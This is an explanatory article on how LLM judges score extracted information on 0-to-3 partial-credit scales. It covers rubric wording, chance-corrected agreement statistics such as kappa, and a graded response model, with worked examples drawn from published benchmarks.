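# Scoring extracted information from 0 to 3 with an LLM judge: partial credit, agreement with people, and lost distinctions

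## What a 0-to-3 match score is, and how agreement with people is measured

Information extraction is the task of pulling specified facts out of running text, such as the dose from a toxicology report or the melting point from a chemistry paper. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this work. To check their output, people write or verify the right answer for a set of documents (the reference) and compare it with the text that the model extracted (the candidate). When there are thousands of pairs, a second language model (the judge) often makes the comparison. On a 0-to-3 match scale, the judge gives each candidate a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 1 and 2 are partial credit.

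*From archive to resource* (Vieira-Vieira, Schneider Chernov and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the drug companies Bayer and Roche that used language models to extract details such as animal strain and route of dosing from old reports of animal studies. At Bayer, an expert spent about 86 hours filling in 44 fields for 205 studies by hand to create reference values. Each full run of the extraction pipeline then produced about 9,000 values to compare with these references, and the team repeated the run as it refined its prompts. The team's judge rated each value correct, partially correct or incorrect.

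### Why exact string matching fails

In the simplest comparison, a program checks whether the candidate and reference are the same string of characters, without a judge. That is enough for a catalogue number, but most facts have more than one correct wording. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a toolbox for building databases of materials synthesis from published papers, the mineral hydroxyapatite can appear under its name or as the formula Ca10(PO4)6(OH)2. Using a language model instead of string comparison to match the names roughly doubled the number of materials with both a human and a machine score.

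*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human marks on question answering, where the answer is usually a short span of a given passage. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers from eight models as correct or incorrect. Exact matching, which counts "93.5%" as wrong when the reference is "93.5", correlated with the human marks at only 0.22 on average, where 1 would be perfect. F1, a measure of how many words two texts have in common, reached 0.40, and the best of three LLM judges reached 0.85. On the HotpotQA dataset, 7.1% of the answers from the model Mixtral 8x7B passed the exact test, while one of the judges accepted 89.0%. These results are a good reason to use a judge, but they are no evidence that a judge can handle four levels, because these judges gave yes-or-no verdicts.

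### The four anchors, and a case they leave open

Each level of the match scale has an anchor, which is the wording in the judge's instructions that defines it. A 3 means the candidate closely matches the reference, a 2 means it captures the main idea, a 1 means it only overlaps with the reference, and a 0 means it is unrelated. Other tasks use similar scales. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a judge scores a model's guesses at a hidden word as the exact word (3), a close neighbour (2), the broad category only (1) or unrelated (0).

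This example illustrates the anchors with a constructed reference and the constructed candidates in the table. The reference, "Rats received 10 mg/kg by oral gavage once a day for 14 days", states five facts: species, dose, route, frequency and duration. Gavage is dosing through a tube into the stomach.

| Level | Anchor | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Closely matches the reference | "Investigators gavaged the rats daily with 10 mg/kg for two weeks" |
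| 2 | Captures the main idea | "Rats received 10 mg/kg by mouth every day" |
| 1 | Only overlaps with the reference | "The study used rats and ran for 14 days" |
| 0 | Unrelated to the reference | "Technicians stored the serum samples at −20 °C" |

The level 3 candidate states all five facts in different words. The level 2 candidate omits the duration and is too vague about the route. Under the Bayer prompt, "oral" is likewise only partially correct when the reference is "oral gavage". The level 1 candidate gives the species and the duration but nothing about dosing. The Bayer prompt also lists "28 days" and "4 weeks" as only partially correct for one another, so even the level 3 candidate would lose some credit under that rule for writing "two weeks".

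Now suppose the model extracts "Rats received 100 mg/kg by oral gavage once a day for 14 days". Everything is right except the dose, which is ten times too high. A judge could give this a 3 because four of the five facts are right and the wording differs by a single digit. It could give a 2 because the main idea is a two-week gavage study in rats. A toxicologist who regards the dose as the main idea would call the rest mere overlap and give a 1. The anchors clearly exclude only 0, since the candidate is related to the reference, but it would probably get a 0 under some published rubrics.

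The anchors describe how much the two texts share, but don't distinguish missing facts from false ones. A candidate that leaves out the dose ("Rats received the compound by oral gavage once a day for 14 days") has the same four facts right as the one that gives 100 mg/kg. A user will notice a missing dose and look it up, but will copy a wrong one into a database. Word overlap doesn't help either, since the candidate with the tenfold error has an F1 of 0.92 against the reference, while the correct paraphrase at level 3 has only 0.33.

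Some rubrics have a rule for errors. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores models' answers to open-ended questions about laboratory situations, also from 0 to 3. Its anchor for 2 allows omissions but no substantive error that would change the conclusion, and its anchor for 0 includes answers that contradict the evidence. Under those anchors, a tenfold dose error could hardly get a 2 and would most likely get a 0. The prompt in *OmniCapBench* (2026), a test of video descriptions scored from 1 to 5, treats contradictions as severe errors and missing details as less severe. That determines which of the two faulty candidates should score lower, but not what score either should get.

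A scale that mentions errors can still leave it unclear which score an error should get. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) compares statements of cultural norms on a 0-to-4 scale, where a candidate gets a 2 if it "misses or changes an important condition" and a 0 if it is unrelated to the reference or contradicts it. On this scale, an answer of 100 mg/kg for the gavage sentence could get either score, because it both changes an important condition and contradicts the reference.

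Another option is to compare numbers without the judge. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether "CRBN" and "Cereblon" are the same protein, but compares quantities by a fixed rule. Under such a rule, 100 does not match 10, however good the rest of the record is. This requires the extraction to put the dose in its own field rather than in a free-text sentence.

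### From levels to numbers

The four levels form an ordinal scale: a 3 is better than a 2 and a 2 better than a 1, but nothing in the anchors fixes by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The usual next step treats the levels as if they had that property. It divides each score by 3, so that the levels become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and then takes the average. Li and colleagues do this for each judge:

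normalised score = (sum of the scores) ÷ (3 × number of answers) × 100%

*ZenBrain* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, divides a 0-to-5 judge score by 5 in the same way.

The result is easy to misread as the percentage of correct answers. The best model in *LabOPBench*, Claude Opus 4.7, got 45.8%, which is an average of about 1.37 on the 0-to-3 scale. A model could reach that figure by answering about 46% of the questions perfectly and failing the rest, or by scoring 1 or 2 on every question. The average also assumes that every step up the scale is worth the same, although the levels may well be unequally spaced. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports the share of guesses at level 3 and the share at level 2 or above, which avoid this assumption because they depend only on the order of the levels.

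### Exact and within-one agreement

The main way to check whether a judge's scores can be trusted is to compare them with the scores people give the same candidates. Comparing averages is a weak test because errors on individual items can cancel out. A judge that gives 3 and 1 where an expert gives 1 and 3 has the same average as the expert but is wrong on both items. Li and colleagues had two experts rescore about a fifth of one model's answers and found that expert and automatic averages differed by no more than 1.39 percentage points in any of five categories. This supports the averages, but checking individual scores requires comparing them item by item.

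The two simplest item-level statistics are exact agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score, and within-one agreement, the share on which their scores differ by at most one level. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, reports both.

On a short scale, raters can easily reach high within-one agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each pick one of the four levels at random, with every level equally likely. Of the 16 possible pairs of scores, four are identical and six are one level apart (0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, in either order). The raters therefore agree exactly 25% of the time and score within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. The same calculation gives within-one agreement of 78% for three levels and 52% for five, so within-one figures from scales of different lengths are not comparable.

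Real scores are rarely spread evenly, and a lopsided spread raises the agreement expected by chance. If both raters still score at random but give 2 and 3 to 40% of items each, and 0 and 1 to 10% each, their scores fall within one level of each other 76% of the time.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted form

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes chance out of exact agreement. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

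where p_o is the observed exact agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same mix of scores but handed them out without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Every disagreement counts the same in this formula, so a 3 against a 2 is as bad as a 3 against a 0. For ordered levels that throws information away. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of its distance in levels. On a 0-to-3 scale, neighbouring scores cost 1 point, scores two levels apart cost 4, and a 0 against a 3 costs 9. The statistic is

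κ_w = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

A small published table is enough to compute both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, studied whether the quotations that language models attach to medical claims really support them. Their three levels grade how well a quotation supports a claim: fully, partially, or neither. Two of the authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The first annotator and the judge compare as follows:

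| | Judge: fully | Judge: partially | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: fully | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Annotator: partially | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Annotator: neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The diagonal holds 30 + 26 + 8 = 64 of the 70 items, so exact agreement is 64 ÷ 70 = 0.914. Chance agreement is the sum of each row total times the matching column total, divided by 70 squared: (34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) ÷ 4,900 = 0.396. Kappa is then (0.914 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.396) = 0.858.

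For the weighted version, all six disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and each adds 1 point, so the observed penalty is 6. The expected penalty is summed over every cell off the diagonal. The number of items expected in a cell by chance is its row total times its column total, divided by 70. This gives 34 items one level off, at 1 point each, and 8.29 items two levels off, at 4 points each, for an expected penalty of 67.1. The weighted kappa is 1 − 6 ÷ 67.1 = 0.911.

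The second annotator disagreed with the judge on eight items. The annotator called one of these claims fully supported while the judge called it neither, and that item alone accounts for 4 of the 11 penalty points. Kappa is 0.810 and weighted kappa is 0.834. With samples of this size, one large disagreement can noticeably change weighted kappa.

Neither kappa coefficient shows whether the judge scored higher or lower than the annotator when they disagreed. In the table above, the judge gave the lower score in all six disagreements, and it did the same in all eight disagreements with the second annotator. A rater's general tendency to score lower than others is called severity.

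Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Zhang and colleagues chose the 70 claims so that the judge had called 30 fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. Of all 7,049 claims the judge scored for the study, only 120 (1.7%) were in the lowest group. Reweighting the table to match the full set raises the plain kappa from 0.858 to about 0.88 and lowers the weighted kappa from 0.911 to about 0.89, so most of the original gap between them comes from how the team drew the sample. The lowest group also combines two of the judge's original verdicts, "not supported" and "contradicted", so the table can't show whether the judge can tell missing support from contradiction, the distinction that matters in the 100 mg/kg case.

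### What the different statistics pick up

Correlation, another common statistic in these comparisons, measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, not whether they match. *MAASAI* (2026), which tests a system for analysing astronomical data, points out that a judge can score everything one point below people and still rank the answers perfectly. Suppose people give the scores 1, 2 and 3 equally often and the judge is always one level lower. The correlation is 1 and within-one agreement is 100%, but exact agreement is 0%, kappa is −0.29 and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.57. Someone who only wants to rank extraction systems could still use this judge, but anyone who accepts extractions at level 2 or above would lose the good ones that people scored 2.

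Kappa has its own weakness when nearly all the scores are the same, as they will be if the extraction model is good. Suppose two raters score 100 extractions. They agree on a 3 for 90, and each gives a 2 to five others that the other rater scores 3. Exact agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5% because both raters give a 3 to 95% of the items, so kappa is −0.05. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The raters agreed no more often than chance would predict, so their scores are no evidence that they can recognise a flawed extraction, but the low kappa doesn't mean that they often disagree.

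Three further coefficients turn up in the literature:

- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it copes with any number of raters and with missing scores.
- The intraclass correlation treats the levels as true numbers and, in its absolute-agreement form, drops when one rater is consistently lower than another.
- Gwet's AC2 is a weighted coefficient for ordered scores that reacts less to a lopsided mix of levels, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

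The choice of coefficient can change the measured agreement on the same data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same pair of clinicians. AC1 is the unweighted version of AC2. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a student-advice chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. An unweighted kappa for several raters was lower than ordinal alpha because the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness, and unweighted kappa treats a one-point difference as full disagreement.

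No agreement coefficient has a natural pass mark, and people disagree with one another too. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore compares each judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of five human experts. *Verifiable by Construction* allows the same comparison with two annotators. They gave the same label to 64 of the 70 claims, with a kappa of 0.853. The first annotator and the judge also agreed on 64 claims. The weighted kappa is lower between the two annotators (0.858) than between the first annotator and the judge (0.911), because one of the annotators' six disagreements spans two levels.

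## Published rubrics: how the levels are worded and turned into numbers

Measured agreement between an LLM judge and people depends on how the levels are worded as well as on the judge. Two prompts can both give half marks for a partly right answer but differ on which answers count as partly right, and the reported averages won't show this difference. But many teams publish the full prompt in an appendix or in their code, so readers can compare the rules line by line.

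### What each boundary asks the judge to decide

A four-level scale has three boundaries, and the judge applies a different test at each. The score drops from 3 to 2 if the candidate has lost a detail that matters, from 2 to 1 if it has lost the main point, and from 1 to 0 if the two texts don't share a topic.

Separating a 3 from a 2 requires a rule about which details matter. *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, from the graph machine learning library PyTorch Geometric, has a strict one. Its judge can answer 0, 2 or 4, and the first prompt reserves the 4 for an answer equivalent to the reference "in all terms, topics, numbers, metrics, dates and units", so a single wrong unit rules out the top score.

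*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the judge's discretion. The benchmark tests AI systems that write research reports from a user's files and a fixed collection of web pages. The judge, GPT-5.1, receives a list of short facts and scores each 1.0, 0.5 or 0.0, depending on how fully the report covers it. A 1.0 requires that no "significant details" are missing, but the prompt doesn't define "significant".

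Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models to describe features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that respond to particular kinds of input. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each description from 1 to 5 against a reference description. A 5 means "same as expected, or highly similar". The prompt gives a 5 to "mentions of Shakespeare's plays" when the reference is "references to works by Shakespeare", even though the description leaves out the sonnets.

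Three-level scales have only one middle level for answers that would score either 1 or 2 on the match scale. In *DR3-Eval*, one of the facts is that Shanghai's garbage classification would reach 95% coverage by 2023. A report that mentions "significant results" in Shanghai gets 0.5, although it omits the rate, which is surely the main point. Under the same prompt's main rule, a report that gives the 95% and omits only the year would also get 0.5. On the match scale, the first report would get a 1 and the second a 2.

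A rubric can have this boundary without mentioning a main point. On the feature-description scale, a 3 is "somewhat related" and a 2 is "mostly unrelated". The judge has to rely mainly on the examples, in which sunny weather and rain for climate conditions is a 3, and dogs and cats for farm animals is a 2.

The published rules differ most on which answers get a 0. PyTorch Geometric uses two prompts, and the second gives 0 to an answer that is "inaccurate, incomplete, or unrelated". Read literally, this rule gives the same score to an answer on the right topic with one fact missing and an answer about something else. The first prompt would give the answer with the missing fact a 2. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a refusal to guess and an unrelated guess both get 0.

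The combined effect is easiest to see with an answer that is true but too general. The table shows what happens to such an answer under three rubrics. The first comes from Vieira-Vieira and colleagues, who extracted study details from old animal-study reports. The example in the last row is made up.

| Rubric | Reference | Candidate | Level | Contribution to the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
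| Vieira-Vieira and colleagues | "Oral Gavage" | "Oral" | Partially correct | The same as a correct value |
| Xie and colleagues | "EPNP algorithm" | "PnP algorithm" | 0.5 | None |
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | "leaf" | "plant" | 1 out of 3 | None |

All three rubrics recognise the answer as partly right, but one then counts it as a success and the other two as a failure.

### A true 0-to-3 scale: guesses at a hidden word

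*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* is one of the few studies that score on exactly four levels, from 0 to 3. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain words about the internal activity of another model, called the subject. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative subjects learned to give clues without saying the word, and strict subjects learned to refuse. Some subjects were trained only on this task, and for others half the training data was ordinary conversation.

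The researchers then fed each subject's activity to an oracle and asked it for the secret word. They compared three kinds of oracle. The base oracle had trained on the original, unmodified model. An "own" oracle had trained on a subject with the same secret word as the one under test, and a "cross" oracle on a subject with a different word. One would expect the own oracle to be the specialist, but it did worst. These are the headline results for cooperative subjects that trained only on the hidden-word task:

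| Measure | Base oracle | Cross oracles | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Semantic recovery | 99% | 86% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet scored the guesses, about 175 at a time, on the scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (exact word). Inflected forms of the word also got a 3, and guesses that were valid clues for it got a 2. The appendix defines exact recovery as the share of guesses that scored 3 and semantic recovery as the share that scored 2 or above, so "tree" for "leaf" counts only as a semantic recovery.

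The exact row of the table probably doesn't come from the judge's scores, although those definitions imply that the two rows apply different thresholds to one set of scores. The judge scored 25 guesses for each combination of secret word and prompt type, so its percentages can only be multiples of 4, but the detailed results behind the exact row include values such as 77% and 45%. Those values fit a second definition in the same appendix, under which a program checks whether the oracle's answer contains the secret word as a string of letters. The program accepts "leafy" for "leaf" and would also accept "moonlight" for "moon", which a judge might well score as a 2.

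In the exact row, 94%, 71% and 35% are also averages for only one type of prompt, in which the user asks the subject for a hint, although the figure's caption describes an average over all five types. Over all five, the averages are 64%, 35% and 14%. These include a control with unrelated questions, such as sums, where no oracle recovered the word.

The detailed results for the base oracle give the judge's figures at both cuts, so the two can be compared directly. When users pressed the "book" subject to reveal its word, 19 of the 25 guesses (76%) reached level 3 and 21 (84%) reached level 2 or above. Of all 625 guesses that the judge scored for the base oracle on these subjects, 397 got a 3, 220 got a 1 or a 0, and only eight got a 2. A yes-or-no score would have lost very little, because the base oracle almost always either named the word or missed it.

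On hint prompts alone, the judge puts the base oracle at 98% for level 3 and 99% for level 2 or above, so most of the five-point gap in the headline table comes from the change of method and sample, and hardly any from close neighbours. The wider gaps for the cross and own oracles suggest that these made more near misses, but the size of a gap can't be read as the share of guesses that got a 2.

The base oracle scores highest and the own oracle lowest on both measures, so the study's main finding doesn't depend on the cutoff. Evidence that doesn't rely on a judge also supports this finding. With hint prompts, a simple classifier identified the secret word from the own oracle's internal activity about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That activity contained the information, but the oracle didn't state it. Removing the effect of fine-tuning from a block of middle layers made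 the correct word 1.5 to 3 times as likely.

The rubric works well partly because each guess is a single word. A word has no details to omit, so the levels only have to rank closeness in meaning. An extracted sentence can be close in meaning but incomplete, or complete but wrong in one place, so a single scale has to rank different kinds of faults against each other.

### Rules for doubtful cases

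No set of anchors covers every case, so some prompts add a tie-break rule. The one in *DR3-Eval* is generous and conflicts with the prompt's main rule, which gives a fact 1.0 only if the report covers all its core points and 0.5 if it covers some of them. Under the tie-break rule, a judge in doubt should give 1.0 if the report covers more than half of the core meaning, or even if a "reasonable semantic connection" exists. The stated reason is that false positives are preferable to false negatives in a test of recall.

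The prompt splits the Shanghai fact into five core points: the city, the year, garbage classification, the coverage rate and the figure of 95%. A report that says Shanghai measured its coverage rate for garbage classification in 2023, but doesn't give the result, has four of the five points. It scores 0.5 under the main rule and 1.0 under the tie-break. The prompt also has smaller conflicts. Answers that share only keywords with the fact score 0.0 or 0.5 in one list, but 0.5 in the tie-break. The example of "PnP" for "EPNP" is scored 0.5, but it appears under a heading for equivalent answers that deserve 1.0.

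These conflicts matter because Xie and colleagues count only the facts scored 1.0 and divide by the number of facts, so a 0.5 earns nothing. The rules disagree about which cases deserve a 1.0, so a doubtful case counts fully or not at all depending on which rule the judge follows. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, covered about 60% of the facts from users' files, but we can't tell from that figure how often the judge followed the strict rule rather than the generous one.

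The feature-description prompt has a simpler rule: "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5." The five levels become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so choosing 5 instead of 4 adds 0.25 to an item's score. If the judge were unsure about a fifth of the descriptions and would otherwise have chosen 4, the average would rise by five points out of 100. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when it described its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features. The rule applies to both models, so it needn't change the gap between them, but scores from this prompt are not comparable with scores from a prompt without the rule.

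Li and colleagues also used partial credit to check the judge. One person decided which description in each of 100 pairs was closer to its reference, or whether they were equally good. The judge's scores implied the same preference in 64 cases. Agreement rose to 81.25%, the figure given in the main text, when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as a tie for the person and a difference of 0.25 for the judge. The person and the judge preferred opposite descriptions in only three cases. This is decent evidence that the scores put descriptions in roughly the right order, but it doesn't show whether a person would have placed the line between 4 and 5, or between 2 and 3, where the judge did.

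### Half credit, full credit or none

Half credit for a partly right answer is much older than language models. In the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of US government-backed competitions in the late 1980s and the 1990s, computer systems filled in templates from news reports. Scorers classed each slot as correct, partial, incorrect, missing or spurious (filled when it should have been empty). A partial answer earned half a point:

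recall = (correct + 0.5 × partial) ÷ number of slots filled in the reference

precision = (correct + 0.5 × partial) ÷ number of slots the system filled

Recall is the share of the reference that the system recovered, and precision is the share of its output that was right. Teachers gave partial marks long before these measures were in use, and developers of automatic marking adopted their scales. In a 2012 competition for programs that mark short school answers, human markers had scored the answers from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3, and the organisers ranked the programs by quadratic-weighted kappa.

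A paper that scores values as 0, 0.5 or 1 may not give partial matches half credit in its final result. Suppose a judge finds 80 of 100 extracted values correct, 10 partly correct and 10 wrong. Half credit gives 85%. The formula in *DR3-Eval* counts partial matches as zero, which gives 80%. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count them as full matches, which gives 90%. At Bayer, precision averaged 96.2% and recall 95.8% across the 44 fields, but neither figure shows how many matches were only partial.

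PyTorch Geometric keeps the half credit but asks for it twice. It sends the question and both answers to the judge with one prompt, then sends them again with a differently worded prompt in which the two answers have swapped labels. It divides each rating by 4 and takes the average:

score = ½ × (first rating ÷ 4 + second rating ÷ 4)

Averaging the two passes turns three permitted ratings into five possible scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that both passes found a partial match, or that one found an exact match and the other found none. The second case is a sign that the judge is unreliable on that item, but anyone who keeps only the average can't tell it from the first.

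*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) uses the same metric and explains the swap as a way to reduce positional bias, a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. In PyTorch Geometric's code the swap can't do that, because the model's answer comes first in both prompts and only the labels change. The second prompt labels the model's answer as the reference and the correct answer as the one to rate. If the model has left out a fact, the judge is now rating the complete text, so the rule against incomplete answers no longer applies to the omission. If the model has added something, the correct answer now looks incomplete.

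The code that reads the judge's reply searches it for the digits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, and divides the first one it finds by 4. It therefore accepts a 3 or a 1, although both prompts allow only 0, 2 and 4. According to a comment in the code, this is because language models don't always follow instructions. With these extra ratings, the average can take nine values instead of five. Because the code looks for a 4 first, it also counts a reply of "2 out of 4" as a 4.

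Han and colleagues tested the two-pass metric with 54 models as the judge. Three trained annotators marked 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets as 0, 0.5 or 1, and each model scored the same answers. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The researchers placed 27 of these in their top tier, with kappas between 0.753 and 0.813. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa, and Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, the default judge in PyTorch Geometric, had 0.756. GPT-4o met the correlation threshold but missed the top tier with a kappa of 0.728.

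This is good evidence that many models can apply a three-level scale to question answering about as consistently as people do, though the cutoff for the top tier is less reliable than it looks. A judge qualified if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and that standard deviation was calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. Han and colleagues also give no rule for converting an averaged score of 0.25 or 0.75 into one of the annotators' three levels. Because kappa compares categories, the choice of rule could affect the result.

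*Extract, Match, and Score* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a continuous score instead of fixed levels. It splits long answers about company earnings into separate points, then checks whether each point in the reference has a match in the candidate answer. It then gives each matched pair a score between 0 and 1 for completeness, accuracy and level of detail, while unmatched points get 0. The researchers argue that this allows finer distinctions than a yes-or-no check.

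The paper's own results don't clearly support this, because the scale with more possible values did not separate the models better. For three Llama 3.2 models of increasing size, the combined measure of precision and recall was 0.21, 0.35 and 0.40 with the paper's method. An existing method with yes-or-no checks gave 0.21, 0.40 and 0.44, a slightly larger gap between the smallest and largest models. However, the methods also differ in other ways, and the test covered only ten companies and five questions.

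### Why contradiction doesn't fit on a ladder of overlap

All these scales rank candidates by how much they share with the reference, which is a problem when a candidate contradicts it. A contradiction usually repeats most of the original statement, as the gavage sentence with the tenfold dose does. Such a candidate would score near the top of the scale for overlap, even though the consequences of its error warrant a score at the bottom.

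Some published prompts leave it unclear which score an error should get. In *DR3-Eval*, a report that contradicts a fact gets 0.0 under the conditions listed for that score, but "0.0 or 0.5" under a later list of answers that are not equivalent. The second prompt in PyTorch Geometric gives a 2 for "minor discrepancies" and a 0 for an "inaccurate" answer, so an answer with a single wrong number could get either score.

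Scoring every contradiction 0 is a clear rule, but it gives missing and false information the same score. Annotators in *Judge's Verdict* gave a 0 both to answers that didn't address the question and to answers that conflicted with the facts, so the study's high agreement can't show whether the judges can tell the two apart. On such a scale, a system that leaves 10% of the fields blank gets the same average as one that fills those fields with false values, if everything else is equal.

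Counting missing and wrong answers separately solves part of the problem, because an average match score would hide the difference between them. Under the rules of the Message Understanding Conferences, a missing answer lowered only recall, while an incorrect one lowered precision as well. Vieira-Vieira and colleagues count a wrong value as a false positive, which lowers only precision, and a blank as a false negative, which lowers only recall. For the country of the animal supplier, Bayer's pipeline had a recall of 35.5% and a precision of 93.4%, so it often found nothing but was seldom wrong when it gave an answer. For the method of anaesthesia, its precision was only 32.5%, so about two thirds of the values it gave were wrong or had no counterpart in the reference.

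Another solution is to give contradiction a label of its own. A 2013 competition in marking students' answers, part of the SemEval series of language-processing tasks, already had separate labels for "contradictory" and for "partially correct but incomplete". Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, turn such labels into a score. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, each with a checklist of facts that a complete answer should contain. For each item the judge decides whether the answer meets it (1 point), partially meets it (0.5), misses it (0) or contradicts it (−2). An answer that gives the right genus of a plant but not the species partially meets the item. The score for a group of equally important items is

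score = (met + 0.5 × partially met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partially met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A contradiction subtracts two points and also counts as two items in the denominator, so the score always lies between −1 and 1. If the gavage sentence is treated as a checklist of five facts, a candidate that omits the dose scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, and one that gives a false dose scores (4 − 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.33. The size of the penalty is a choice, and if a contradiction instead subtracted one point and counted as one item, the false dose would score (4 − 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.60.

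A single scale from −2 to +2 could follow the same idea, with 0 for missing information, positive scores for partial and full matches, and negative scores for minor and serious contradictions. It would suit short values, where the candidate is right, absent or wrong. A whole sentence would still be hard to score, because a candidate with four true facts and one false one deserves both a positive and a negative score. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each fact separately.

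The penalty also makes the judge's mistakes change the score more. Chen and colleagues built their checklists from simple items because judges are more consistent on pass-or-fail checks than on complex criteria, but the judge still has to choose among four verdicts for each item. If it mistook the false dose for an imprecise one and marked the item as partially met, the score would rise from 0.33 to 0.90, higher than that of the candidate that left the dose out.

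## What four ordered levels can and cannot carry

Even with clearer wording, a judge that scores candidates from 0 to 3 discards the differences within each level and sometimes puts a candidate on the wrong side of a boundary. Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and surveys, modelled both effects decades before LLM judges existed. With their models, we can work out how much we can infer about a candidate from its score, and when we can safely rank two extraction systems by their average scores.

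### How closeness becomes a level

In the threshold model, a level is the visible result of a quantity that nobody observes directly. For extraction, that quantity is the candidate's closeness to the reference, written θ. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed a version for marking reasoning tests, which psychometricians now call the graded response model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to LLM judges. A score comes about as follows:

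1. The candidate has some closeness θ to the reference.
2. The judge forms an impression, which equals θ plus noise.
3. Three thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, turn the impression into a level. An impression below b₁ gives a 0, one between b₁ and b₂ a 1, one between b₂ and b₃ a 2, and one above b₃ a 3.

If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, the probability of reaching level k or higher is

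P(score ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k)))

The threshold b_k is the closeness at which a candidate has an even chance of reaching level k. The discrimination, a, is larger when the judge's impressions contain less noise, and it determines how steeply the probability rises around each threshold. The probability of one particular level is the difference between two neighbouring values:

P(score = k) = P(score ≥ k) − P(score ≥ k + 1)

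For example, if the thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1, a candidate with a closeness of 0.5 is midway between the upper two. A judge with a discrimination of 2 gives it at least level 1 with probability 0.982, at least level 2 with probability 0.731, and level 3 with probability 0.269. Subtracting each probability from the one before it, starting from 1 for level 0, gives the first row of the table. The second row is for a judge with higher discrimination and the same thresholds.

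| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy (a = 2) | 1.8% | 25.1% | 46.2% | 26.9% |
| Sharp (a = 6) | 0.0% | 4.7% | 90.5% | 4.7% |

The right score for this candidate is 2, but the noisy judge gives a 2 less than half the time. Two independent scores from that judge would match 35% of the time, compared with 82% for the sharp judge.

The units of θ are arbitrary, because stretching or shifting the whole scale, including the thresholds, leaves every probability the same. Choi and colleagues fix the units by assuming that closeness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the scored items. A closeness of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation better than average for that set, but we can't infer from it how the candidate would rank in a different set.

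One score per candidate isn't enough to separate closeness from noise. Choi and colleagues ran seven judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model give the same output each time, so repeating the same prompt would have added little. They instead varied the prompt with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, and treated the four versions as repeated measurements of the same item. This exposes only errors that depend on the prompt's wording. If a judge misses a tenfold dose error under all four prompts, the analysis will count the mistake as genuine closeness.

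The model also assumes that candidates differ along a single dimension and that the judge separates them equally well at every threshold. Both assumptions are doubtful for the match scale because its thresholds concern different things, namely lost details, a lost main point and an unrelated topic.

Samejima's data include a case where partial credit didn't fit the model. In 1960, 883 junior high school students near Tokyo took a reasoning test that included arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits. Students who found the first clues but not the whole solution got partial credit. Among students who had solved three or fewer of 12 other problems, the model predicted that about five would get partial credit on one puzzle, but 37 did. Samejima suggested that this puzzle involved a less uniform reasoning process than the others, and noted that students were likely to start it by trial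 and error. Partial credit on a match scale has the same weakness if candidates can get it in unrelated ways, such as omitting a duration or stating a false dose.

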